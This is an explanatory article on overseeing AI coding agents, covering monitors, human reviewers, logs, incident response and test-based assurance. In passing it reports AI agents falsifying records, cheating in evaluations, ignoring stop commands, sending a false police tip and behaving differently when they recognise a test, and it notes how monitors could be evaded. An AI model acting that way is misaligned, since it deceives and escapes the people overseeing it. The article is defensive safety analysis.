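Investigators also use records to test explanations. For Anthropic's follow-up report on its incidents, researchers edited a transcript to make it clearer that the model wasn't in a simulation, then let the model continue from there. It still took offensive actions. Experiments like this require a transcript that matches what the model read. If the software had failed to record one tool result, the researchers would have unknowingly tested the model's response to a different situation.

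Missing log entries can make a monitor look better than it is. Suppose the payments agent makes 100 harmful changes and the monitor misses 30 of them, a miss rate of 30%. If the log has lost 20 of those 30, the company can find at most 80 harmful changes in it, including 10 that the monitor missed, so it calculates a miss rate of 12.5%.

If the log lost 20 harmful changes at random, the estimate would stay close to 30%. But the losses may well not be random, because the same software often sends actions to both the monitor and the log. An action it drops reaches neither, so the monitor can't flag it and nobody later counts it as a miss.

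The company may also train its next monitor on the log, using the reviewer's past decisions as labels. If the reviewer approved the refund fix because of a false "All tests passed", the log contains a harmful change labelled as harmless, and training on it teaches the monitor to let similar changes through. An agent could also falsify labels deliberately, since Anthropic has described test cases in which agents altered records or mislabelled a transcript.

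If a monitor was trained on a log that contains errors, the company has to find the bad examples, remove them and train the monitor again, because correcting the log doesn't change the monitor. If the agent's own software wrote the only record, the company may have no way to tell which examples were bad.

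## People who review, approve and respond

The payments company's log may show that an engineer approved a refund fix, but not whether the engineer read it. With the better monitor described earlier, only 0.5 of 10 harmful changes would go live in 25 weeks without reaching a reviewer. The other 9.5 would be queued for a person to approve or reject. A design that ends with a human decision depends on six assumptions about that person.

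| The design assumes | At the payments company |
|---|---|
| Attention | The engineer reads the twentieth flagged change as carefully as the first |
| Understanding | The engineer can tell a wrong rounding rule from a right one |
| Time | The queue leaves enough minutes for each change |
| Independence | The engineer forms a view without leaning on the score or the agent's description |
| Honesty | The engineer doesn't want the harmful change to go live |
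| Authority | The engineer can reject a change or stop the agent, and no manager will quietly reverse it |

Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, distinguish control, which aims to prevent failures, from oversight, which often focuses on detecting and correcting them. They treat the ability to detect a failure as the one essential requirement for oversight, and point out that further review can make up for lapses but not for a lack of understanding. A tired engineer who misses a wrong rounding rule might catch it on a second review, but more reviews won't help an engineer who doesn't know the correct rule. They also doubt that anyone can usefully oversee code changes in real time, because even a system's developers often don't understand what a change will do.

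Developers who use agents report similar difficulties. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 of them in *From Delegation to Action Approval*. Of these, 51% found it hard to spot problems in plausible-looking code, and 69% agreed that line-by-line review can't keep up with the code agents write.

### How much gets past an imperfect reviewer

Suppose the reviewer recognises 70% of the harmful changes in the queue. Of the 9.5 that the monitor flags, the reviewer rejects 6.65 and approves 2.85. Together with the 0.5 that the monitor missed, about 3.4 of the 10 harmful changes go live, nearly seven times as many as with a perfect reviewer. If m is the monitor's miss rate and r is the share of flagged harmful changes that the reviewer recognises, then

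share of harmful changes that go live = m + (1 − m)(1 − r)

The table shows how many of the 10 go live. The last row uses a pessimistic case of 13.6%, the share of clearly dangerous commands that Anthropic's paid testers refused.

| Reviewer recognises | Monitor misses 5% | Monitor misses 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.5 | 5 |
| 70% | 3.4 | 6.5 |
| 13.6% | 8.7 | 9.3 |

If the reviewer recognises 70% of the flagged harmful changes, replacing the better monitor with one that misses nothing would stop only 0.35 more harmful changes. Raising the reviewer's share from 70% to 80% would stop 0.95 more. The company would therefore gain more by helping its reviewer, though software may be easier to buy.

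The company has to measure r to know which row it is in. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) reports that the leading AI companies haven't published such a measurement for their own reviewers, and that less than 0.01% of agent activity reaches dedicated human safety review. The paper proposes planting flaws, such as a code change with a back door, across the agents' work and counting how many get past both the monitors and the people. The share that gets past both is an estimate of the whole formula, so it would reveal a weak reviewer even if the monitor looked excellent.

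### Faults that hardly ever appear

People are more likely to miss things that rarely appear. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures that resembled X-rays of luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

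Experts also miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare. Specialists who read mammograms missed 30% of the cancers mixed into ordinary clinical work, where cancer is rare, but only 12% of the same cancers in a set where cancer was common.

The payments company's monitor helps reviewers stay attentive. Only 1 in 1,000 of the agent's changes is harmful, but almost 9% of the changes the monitor flags are, so a reviewer who reads only flagged changes finds harmful ones often enough to keep looking.

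That advantage shrinks if the agent improves. Suppose it makes 1 harmful change in 25 weeks instead of 10 harmful changes. Harmful changes would then fall to about 1% of the queue, and the share the reviewer misses would rise from 16% to 30%, going roughly by Wolfe and colleagues' figures. The number of harmful changes that go live would fall from about 2 to 0.3. The company would still be much safer, but by a factor of six rather than the ten it might have expected. The real factor could be quite different, because those figures come from scanning pictures, which differs a great deal from reading code.

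Reviewers may also be more likely to miss kinds of fault that they rarely see. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a study of a baggage-screening game with 78 illegal items. Players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. A reviewer who rejects a broken test every week may still overlook the one change in two years that sends payments to the wrong account.

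Airports insert fake images of weapons into real X-rays, partly to keep screeners alert. The company could plant harmful changes in the review queue to keep its reviewer alert, and use the results to estimate r. The gate would have to block the planted changes even when the reviewer approves them.

Some misses happen because people answer too quickly. In one set of simple searches, volunteers who could correct their last answer caught their mistakes. A short delay between approval and installation would give the engineer the same chance. The delay probably wouldn't help an engineer who had misunderstood the code, since they would have no reason to reconsider.

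### When the machine has already given its opinion

*Automation bias* is the tendency to favour a machine's suggestion over other evidence. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion, with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. The first 10 suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

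| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists were right less than half the time when the AI's suggestion was wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, warns against applying this result to clinical practice, because the AI in the study was simulated.

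In a more recent study, reported in AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, a team led by Yan Chen at the University of Nottingham had 10 readers interpret mammograms alone, then again six weeks later with a commercial tool that marks suspicious areas. On cancers that the tool failed to mark, the median reader's detection rate fell from 71% without the tool to 39% with it. Eye tracking showed that readers also looked slightly less closely at these cases when they used the tool.

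The tool's false alarms did less damage than its misses. Readers correctly cleared 39% of the healthy cases it had marked, compared with 21% when they worked alone. This was a pilot with few readers and an unusual number of AI errors, but it suggests that readers can dismiss a machine's false alarm more easily than find what it has missed.

At the payments company, the reviewer mostly sees changes that the monitor has flagged, so they seldom encounter the more dangerous kind of suggestion. An engineer who reads every change to the account ledger, including those that score 12, would encounter it. If the score appears at the top of the page, the company may lose much of the protection it wanted from the extra reading. The software could hide both the score and the agent's "All tests passed" message until the engineer has recorded a verdict.

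If the score is hidden, the engineer may miss a fault that the monitor caught. The company can prevent most of these misses by showing the engineer the score after they answer and asking them to look again if the two disagree. The engineer's first answer would also be a record of how well they do without the monitor.

### Habits of approval

Coding agents often ask for permission many times in a session. Anthropic reported earlier in 2026 that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts, and in August it reported 97%. A high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless, because a perfectly attentive user would approve 97% of requests if 97% were harmless.

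Two other findings make carelessness a more likely explanation. Anthropic's testers approved most of the clearly dangerous commands they were shown. Anthropic also reports that users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval, so the same people do push back on some requests. Developers may have opinions about the order of the work in a plan but see nothing to discuss in a single shell command, which may explain part of the gap.

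Many users avoid the prompts. In the August report, 62% had at some point turned permission checks off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and 25% of interactive sessions started with the checks off. New users approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, according to The Decoder. That share passes 40% by the time users have run about 750 sessions, according to Resilient Cyber. Wu and colleagues note that experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, so some of them may be watching the agent instead of approving each action.

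Developers who review an agent's code carefully don't seem to review its actions more carefully than other developers do. Wu and colleagues asked developers how often they approved seven types of agent action, such as running destructive commands or reading secret files, without close review. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type this way, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could easily be chance. At the payments company, an engineer could read every line of the refund fix and still approve, without checking it closely, a command that copies the customer database, which would leave no trace in the code.

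Developers who knew about the risks weren't more careful either. Of those who knew of at least one security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The link remained after the researchers adjusted for how much people used agents. Knowledge of incidents probably doesn't cause carelessness, but these figures give little reason to expect awareness training to help. The figures are self-reported, and the sample wasn't meant to represent all developers.

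Asking users fewer questions can also backfire. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) gave 113 people without software backgrounds a simulated day in which an agent took 18 actions, 7 of them outside what the user had asked for. One group decided whether to approve each action as it came up. Another group first set standing rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of consequence, such as spending money or deleting something.

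About 40% of unrequested actions went through when people approved actions one at a time, compared with about 60% in the group that wrote rules. The rules reduced the average number of prompts from 18 to about 11, but participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions themselves. They personally approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in this group. Yan compared whole designs, so the experiment can't show why people who had written rules then approved more. They may have felt that the rules had already dealt with the danger.

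### Whether requiring a reviewer can make things worse

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) examines 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. Green argues that people mostly can't do what these policies ask of them, for reasons like those above. The policies then do harm by making it easier to adopt a flawed algorithm. Officials who would have rejected the algorithm on its own accept it because a person will check it. When it goes wrong, the person who checked it tends to get the blame, and the agency and the supplier escape much of it.

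The payments company's directors might likewise refuse to let an agent edit refund code unsupervised, then agree once they hear that an engineer approves every risky change. If that engineer recognises 13.6% of the harmful changes, the directors have accepted most of the risk they meant to refuse. The engineer's name will also be on each harmful change they approve. Manheim and Homewood call a similar arrangement a "veneer" of human oversight, in which a person ticks a box but the system isn't built to respect their judgement.

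The usual reply is that these failures come from badly designed review, and that better design helps. The survey by Wu and colleagues provides some evidence for this. Developers who inspected diffs (line-by-line comparisons of the old and new code) were less likely to approve four of the seven types of action without close review. Diffs may help by giving people something concrete to check, or careful people may just be more likely to inspect them.

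Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115 about permission requests. They suggest making it clear whether an action can be undone, and separating what an agent is allowed to do from what the user meant it to do. They also warn designers not to treat repeated approval as a lasting preference, since it may only reflect fatigue. For example, if software stops asking after an engineer has allowed a command ten times, it could be relying on approvals the engineer gave when tired.

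Dratsch suggested showing radiologists how probable each of the AI's outputs is, teaching them how the system reasons and making them feel accountable for their decisions (Medical Xpress, 2023). These ideas are sensible, but so were the standing rules that Yan tested, and those made protection worse. A company therefore can't assume that a sensible design will help reviewers catch more.

The reply is therefore a weaker answer to Green than it first appears, since he doesn't want to abolish review. He wants an agency to justify using an algorithm in the first place, show evidence that the proposed oversight works, and submit both to the public for approval. A company would go some way towards meeting his objection if it measured and published its reviewer's miss rate, but not if it only improved its approval screen.

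Article 14 of the EU's AI Act is closer to the policies Green criticises, though it is more specific than most. It requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people assigned to this must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
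- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the system's output correctly
- ignore, override or reverse that output
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar that brings it to a safe halt

Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. Articles 14 and 26 together cover understanding and authority fairly well. Their only provision for independence is that people should be aware of automation bias, which may achieve little if awareness works no better than it did among the developers in the survey. Article 14 doesn't set a minimum time per decision or require anyone to measure how many errors the overseers catch.

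Manheim and Homewood object that the Act assumes, without giving evidence, that oversight will be effective, and leaves standards bodies to work out what makes it meaningful. Those bodies have some time, because the EU has postponed Article 14 along with the logging rules in Article 12. Neither article is likely to apply to the payments company's coding agent.

### Insiders and two-person approval

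Better screens and shorter queues help only reviewers who want to find harmful changes. An insider is someone who misuses access the organisation has given them. At the payments company, an insider could be a reviewer who approves a change that diverts refunds to a friend's account, or an administrator who raises the threshold for an afternoon.

The standard defence is two-person approval, which requires two people to agree before a sensitive action goes ahead. The US catalogue of security controls calls it dual authorisation and suggests rotating the people involved to make collusion harder. The EU's AI Act similarly requires at least two competent people to separately confirm a remote biometric identification match before anyone acts on it, unless an exception applies.

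Software companies have long had a weak form of this, though they haven't always thought of it as a defence against fraud. One engineer writes a change and another reviews it, so a dishonest engineer needs either a careless colleague or an accomplice. That protection is lost when an engineer tells a coding agent to write a change and then reviews it, because only one person has been involved, even though the log lists an author and a reviewer. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, only 21% of developers relied on another developer to review the agent's code.

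The payments company can restore the protection with a rule that whoever gave the agent a task may not approve the result. The gate needs to enforce this rule, so the log has to record who requested each change. An administrator who can create accounts could still approve a change twice under different names, so changes to the list of reviewers also need two people.

Two reviewers should also catch more honest mistakes. If each recognises 70% of harmful changes and their misses are independent, both miss only 9% of the flagged ones. About 1.4 of the 10 harmful changes then go live, including the 0.5 that the monitor missed, compared with 3.4 for a single reviewer. If the second engineer sees the first one's approval and approves without reading the change, the figure remains 3.4, and the company loses its defence against a dishonest first reviewer. The software should therefore hide the first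 verdict until the second engineer has given theirs.

Two-person approval roughly doubles the reading time, so the company might require it only for changes to the ledger, refund destinations, the gate and the threshold. One engineer should be able to stop the agent alone, because having to find a colleague at three in the morning could delay an urgent stop. A dishonest engineer could stop the agent without good reason, but that would only be an inconvenience.

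### Whether the response comes in time

An alarm prevents harm only if people can finish responding before the harm becomes irreversible:

time to notice + time to decide + time to act < time to irreversible harm

Manheim and Homewood call the failure of this condition a speed mismatch. The payments company hardly has to worry about it for changes that the monitor flags, because the gate holds each one until somebody approves it, and a slow reviewer only delays the business. The condition matters for harmful changes that are already live, either because the monitor missed them or because the reviewer approved them.

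Suppose one of these goes live at 2 p.m. and changes the destination of that day's payouts, which leave at 6 p.m. A check on the accounts raises an alarm at 3 p.m. The engineer on duty needs two hours to find the cause and half an hour to undo the change, so the company stops the payouts with half an hour to spare. If the same thing happens on a Saturday and the engineer doesn't look at the alarm until 6 p.m., the money is gone, even though the alarm was just as accurate.

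A surge of alarms can delay the human response, just as a weekend can. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* warns that even when monitors are accurate enough, many flags at once may greatly increase the time people need to review and fix problems. If an engineer can investigate 4 alarms a day and 60 arrive together, the last one waits about three weeks. The company needs to sort alarms by how soon the possible harm would become irreversible, because the most suspicious alarm may not be the most urgent.

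Some harm happens too fast for any review queue to prevent. In one of the test incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July 2026, a harmful software package was online for about an hour and ran on 15 systems, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). Someone who checked for problems once a day would almost certainly have been too late.

One remedy is to let software act without waiting for a human decision, as Anthropic's classifier for escape attempts does, though this also stops some harmless tasks. The company can also give people longer to respond, for example by holding payouts to new accounts for a day or applying new refund code to 1% of customers first. Manheim and Homewood give the example of banks, which don't have to catch every fraud as it happens because they can reverse some payments afterwards.

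The person responding also needs a stop control that works whatever the agent does. Yan reports that a safety researcher told an agent to "confirm before acting", but it began deleting messages from her inbox anyway and continued after she told it to stop. Her instructions were only text for the model to read, so they couldn't force it to stop. At the payments company, the engineer on duty should be able to cancel the agent's credentials and shut down its sandbox, and should practise doing both. The engineer also needs to know that nobody will punish them for a false alarm on the busiest shopping day of the year, or they may spend the available time looking for a manager to share the decision.

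### The false tip in Philadelphia

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder through a Philadelphia police website during an automated test. The test had the model make up tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. Anthropic had told it not to log in, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but hadn't ruled out sending forms, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026).

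The police didn't know about the tip until Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), they then found it in the website's records, marked as spam and never forwarded to them. The department called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Bot Mutiny.

The tip seems to have done little harm, but Anthropic's response had nothing to do with that. If the website had passed the tip on, a detective could have started following up the next morning and perhaps contacted the victim's family. Harm might have come within a day, but people took nearly twelve weeks to notice, decide and tell the police. Even a company that reviewed its test records every week would probably have been too late.

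Anthropic has turned off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches behaviour like this. Confirming this before restoring access seems right, since a company that may take months to notice a problem shouldn't rely on its response to prevent harm.

### Reporting deadlines

Several laws set deadlines for telling the authorities about serious incidents.

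| Law | Who must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Operational Resilience Act | Financial firms, including payment companies | First notice within 4 hours of classifying an incident as major, and within 24 hours of becoming aware of it |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | 15 days after becoming aware, 10 days for a death, and 2 days for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure |
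| California's SB 53 | Developers of the most capable AI models | 15 days after discovering a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |

A false tip that nobody acted on probably wouldn't count as a serious incident under any of these laws. More generally, each deadline runs from when the organisation learns of the incident, which may be months after it happened. A developer could take 70 days to notice a failure, report it 10 days later and still meet a 15-day limit.

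Deadlines like these shorten the time between noticing an incident and reporting it. That can protect people elsewhere who use the same system, and it gives regulators a record of what goes wrong. But the deadlines don't help companies notice incidents sooner, and may discourage them from looking, since a company doesn't have to report an incident it hasn't discovered. Manheim and Homewood mention this incentive and suggest external review and audits as a partial remedy.

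For its own purposes, the payments company can measure delays from when the harm begins. If the first wrong refund went out on 3 March and an engineer noticed the problem on 24 March, the delay was three weeks, however quickly the company then wrote to the regulator. It can compare those three weeks with how long it has to recover the money.

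## Tests used to decide that a part can be trusted

People may take weeks to notice a failure, so the payments company needs evidence that a part works before relying on it. To test the monitor, an engineer collects some harmful changes, runs the monitor on them and compares the share it misses with a limit the company has set. If the share is under the limit, the company lets low-scoring changes go live without a person reading them. The company then also assumes that the changes the monitor reads next year will resemble the ones in the test, which the test can't check.

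### What a clean test supports

Suppose the engineer writes 300 harmful changes and the monitor flags all of them. Its true miss rate could still be above zero, because a monitor that rarely misses will often get through 300 cases without a miss. If p is the true miss rate and the n tests are independent, the chance of a clean result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

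(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the *rule of three*.

| Tests with no failures | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | 10% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule of three to surgeons, some of whom were reporting no deaths from new kinds of keyhole surgery. A surgeon who has done 60 operations without a death can only rule out a death rate above about 5%.

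The 95% means that a monitor with a true miss rate of 1% would pass all 300 tests only about 5% of the time. If the company tried 20 such monitors, it should expect one to pass by luck. If it kept whichever one passed, it would need to test that monitor again on new cases.

A single miss in the 300 tests would raise the bound to about 1.6%. The bound is also higher when there are fewer tests. Anthropic measured auto mode's miss rate on 52 real actions, and even if the classifier had caught all of them, the bound would have been about 6%.

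Only harmful changes can be used to measure the miss rate. The agent submits 400 changes a week, but if only 10 harmful changes appear every 25 weeks, the company would need more than 14 years to collect 300 of them. It therefore has to invent most of its test cases, which makes it harder to claim that they resemble real harmful changes.

### When the tests don't resemble the work

An engineer testing a monitor might save time by thinking of ten faults and writing 30 versions of each. If the monitor catches one version of a fault, it will probably catch the other 29, so this is closer to 10 tests than to 300. With ten tests and no misses, the 95% upper confidence bound on the monitor's miss rate is about 26%.

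The test cases could also be independent but leave out some kinds of harmful change. Suppose the monitor catches every harmful change except half of the rounding faults. If the engineer didn't include any rounding faults in the test, the monitor gets a perfect score. If a fifth of real harmful changes are rounding faults, its miss rate in use is 10%, ten times the bound the test seemed to support.

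Some inputs are too rare to appear in a test but common enough to appear in use. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) calls these inputs black swans when they make an AI system fail catastrophically. If 1 in 10,000 harmful changes is of this kind, a random sample of 300 harmful changes has a 3% chance of including one.

The rule of three also assumes that nobody is choosing changes because the monitor will miss them. A monitor with a miss rate of 0.5% has a 22% chance of passing all 300 tests, and it would work well against honest mistakes. But an attacker who could test drafts on a copy of the monitor would submit only one that passed. The company can hire people to search for misses, but, as Anderson warned, it learns little if they find none. Clymer and colleagues point out that evaluators may also put in less effort than users collectively do after release.

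### Why testing can't establish very low failure rates

Software that controls an aircraft may be required to have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long testing this would take. A program that just met the requirement would fail about once in 10 billion hours. Waiting for one failure would take more than a million years with one copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies.

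Engineers can also fix each bug they find and extrapolate from the improvement, but Butler and Finelli show that this doesn't save enough time. In one experimental program, the chance of failure on each input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would need 23 fixes to reach the aircraft standard, and finding the last bug alone would take about 340,000 years.

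Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by asking what an observer should believe after watching a program run without failing. If the observer had no prior opinion about its reliability and it has run for t₀ hours, then

chance of running another t hours without failure = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the program has an even chance of running for another 1,000. The observer would have to watch it run for a billion hours without a failure before it had an even chance of running for a billion more.

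A stronger prior belief would help, but the company would need a good reason for it, such as the supplier's record. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, the chance that a supplier's next product meets the standard is (n + 1)/(n + 2) if its last n products all did. After ten successes out of ten, the next product still has a 1 in 12 chance of failing to meet the standard, even if it is just like the old ones. They found that combining such a record with a long test without failures allows a stronger claim, though not a dramatically stronger one.

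The payments company doesn't need aircraft standards for most of its work. With 10 harmful changes every 25 weeks, a monitor with a 1% miss rate would let one through about every five years. That is probably acceptable for a refund that is a cent too high, but not for a change that could empty every customer's account. In a later article, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini reject the common reading that they had set a fixed numerical limit on what anyone can establish. The limit depends on the system and the evidence available.

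The company can also run tests much faster than its agent submits changes. Butler and Finelli accept that this helps. If a system handles one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, even testing it to the aircraft standard would take only about 1.3 years.

Littlewood and Strigini argue that when computers make large tests easy to run, people have more reason to worry about whether they can trust the software that runs the tests and the *oracle*, which decides whether each answer was right. The company could have a model write 30,000 changes meant to be harmful and claim a miss rate below 0.01% if the monitor flagged them all. But if 30 of those changes were harmless, a perfect score would mean that the monitor had flagged those too. The engineer should suspect that it was reacting to something other than harm, such as the style of the model that wrote the changes.

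### Models that recognise tests

A language model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Fortune (2025) reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 told its evaluators, "I think you're testing me," and asked them to be honest.

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well 12 models can distinguish tests from real use. They collected 746 records of conversations and agent sessions, and asked the models questions such as whether the requester seemed to have a genuine need. The AUROC, which is the chance that a model rates a random test as more test-like than a random piece of real use, ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, compared with 0.5 for guessing. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each did better than the same company's older ones. In *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, Chow (2026) reports that Chinese models went from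 almost no awareness of tests to nearly the level of American ones within months.

Li and colleagues asked the models directly, so their results show what models can recognise, but not what they notice unprompted or whether they act on it. Anthropic has looked for both by examining models' internal activity during safety audits. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that awareness of being tested appeared to shape a substantive choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema complains that Anthropic says little about whether those choices made the model look better or worse.

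Studies disagree about whether models do better or worse in tests than in real situations. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models in OpenAI's safety tests and in similar real situations, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose moved success rates in one direction when the stated purpose was right and in the other when it was wrong.

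By contrast, peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, found that a model behaved better when told it was being tested. In a task that offered a chance to cheat, Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% after peralice added a line saying the task was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the same line lowered the rate only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the result tentative because it comes from a couple of days' work. The result may also fit with Hsu and Arnesen's finding, because the added line hinted at the test's purpose.

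If a model behaves differently in tests, an evaluator can't solve the problem by discarding the runs in which it mentions being tested. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams trained models to use a harmless coding habit more often in tests than in real use. After they removed every detected mention of testing from one model's reasoning, it still used the habit 7 percentage points more often in tests. For a smaller model, the difference was 65 points.

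Suppose the payments company's monitor is especially careful whenever it recognises a test, and never misses a harmful change then. If it recognises a share d of n tests, only the other n(1 − d) provide evidence about how it behaves in real use. The bound on its miss rate in real use is then about

3 / [n(1 − d)]

If the model recognises 90% of 300 tests, a perfect score puts the upper bound on its failure rate at 10%, not 1%. If it recognises all of them, a perfect score supports no bound. The company usually won't know what fraction of the tests the model recognises, so it can't simply correct the result. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that one outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model mentioned being tested so often that the evaluator considered its own tests unreliable.

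Most of this research concerns models doing tasks, so it may overstate or understate the effect on a model that judges other models' work. The company can reduce the risk by putting each planted fault in a copy of a real change and sending it through the ordinary queue. It can then ask another model to pick out the planted changes. If that model does much better than chance, the monitor may be able to recognise them too. The gate doesn't need this precaution, because an engineer can read its code and confirm that it treats test changes like any others.

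### How to estimate what a monitor misses

A test with planted faults measures how often the monitor misses faults that somebody thought to plant. To find out what it misses in ordinary work, the company needs examples of faults from that work, and it can use only the ones that somebody has found.

UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes cybersecurity tests in which models look for a hidden sequence of characters in a simulated system while following set rules. UK AISI counts an action as cheating if it breaks those rules or goes outside the task. Every model in the study tried to cheat in some runs, though nobody had told them to.

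A language model monitored the runs for cheating. UK AISI revised this monitor several times to reduce false alarms, and estimated its miss rate by running it on examples of cheating that people had identified. The institute doesn't report the estimate, but warns that the results are lower bounds because the monitor may have missed some cases.

The estimated miss rate may be too low, because the cases people find by hand are probably easier to spot than the rest. Suppose people find 50 examples and the monitor catches 45 of them, so its estimated miss rate is 10%. In the full set of runs, the monitor flags 90 real cases, so the estimated total is 100. If there were another 40 cases too subtle for people or the monitor to find, the monitor would have missed 50 of 140, or 36%.

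False alarms inflate the count. If 20 of the monitor's 110 flags were wrong, it would have found only 90 real cases, and 110 would not be a reliable lower bound. Somebody has to check the flags before the company can treat their number as a minimum.

Asking the models wouldn't have filled the gaps, because they didn't consistently admit to cheating and described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention it either. But evidence from other sources can help. In one case, a model's attempt to reach the institute's own systems set off a security alert, which didn't depend on the monitor or on the model's honesty.

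Cheating can also invalidate a test of the monitor itself. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which a model recognised a benchmark and obtained its answers. The list of planted changes shouldn't be kept in the code repository if the payments company's monitor can open files there.

### Safety cases

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. Its main advantage over a test score is that the people making the argument have to write down their assumptions, so that others can challenge each one separately.

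Clymer and colleagues propose six steps for AI systems. Developers describe the whole system and where it will run, list the outcomes they can't accept, and justify their assumptions about the setting. They then divide the system into parts, assess the risk from each part alone, and assess the risk from the parts together. The table shows how the payments company might write the portion about its monitor.

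| Assumption | Evidence | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The monitor misses less than 1% of harmful changes like those in the test | It flagged 300 out of 300 | The 300 turn out to be versions of a few faults |
| The test changes resemble real ones | Engineers based them on past incidents and on the agent's present tasks | A real harmful change of a kind not in the test |
| The monitor behaves the same way in tests and in use | Another model couldn't pick out the planted changes | An investigator finds that test cases have a recognisable format |
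| The model and its instructions are the ones the company tested | The supplier promises a fixed version, and the company stores a hash of the instructions | The supplier replaces the model |
| The company can tolerate an occasional miss | It holds payouts for a day and can reverse most changes | The agent gets work with irreversible effects |

The table lets an engineer object that the test contains no currency conversions, which the agent began writing last month. A score of "300 out of 300" alone would give the engineer little basis for that objection.

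People can still leave out the most important assumption, and those who write a safety case usually want the system approved. Clymer and colleagues cite an inquiry into the crash of a Nimrod, a British military aircraft, whose author wanted to replace safety cases with "risk cases" that concentrate on how a system could fail. They recommend having both, with independent experts writing the risk case and regulators making sure it gets at least as much effort as the safety case. The payments company could ask an engineer who didn't choose the monitor to argue against trusting it.

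A safety case can be useful even when it doesn't succeed. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines an argument that an AI research agent wouldn't sabotage its developer's work. One of its four main claims is that the agent's error rate will stay within a set limit during use. Buhl and colleagues don't think anyone can yet make a strong case this way, but their sketch identifies which claims need more research. They report that Google DeepMind has committed to producing safety cases for future models that pass certain capability thresholds, and that Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to similar documents.

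### When trust should expire

Test results apply only to the version that the company tested. Littlewood and Strigini warn that an attempt to fix a fault may introduce a worse one, with no limit to how much less reliable the program could become. Engineers can regain confidence only by running the new version for a long time without seeing the fix cause a failure.

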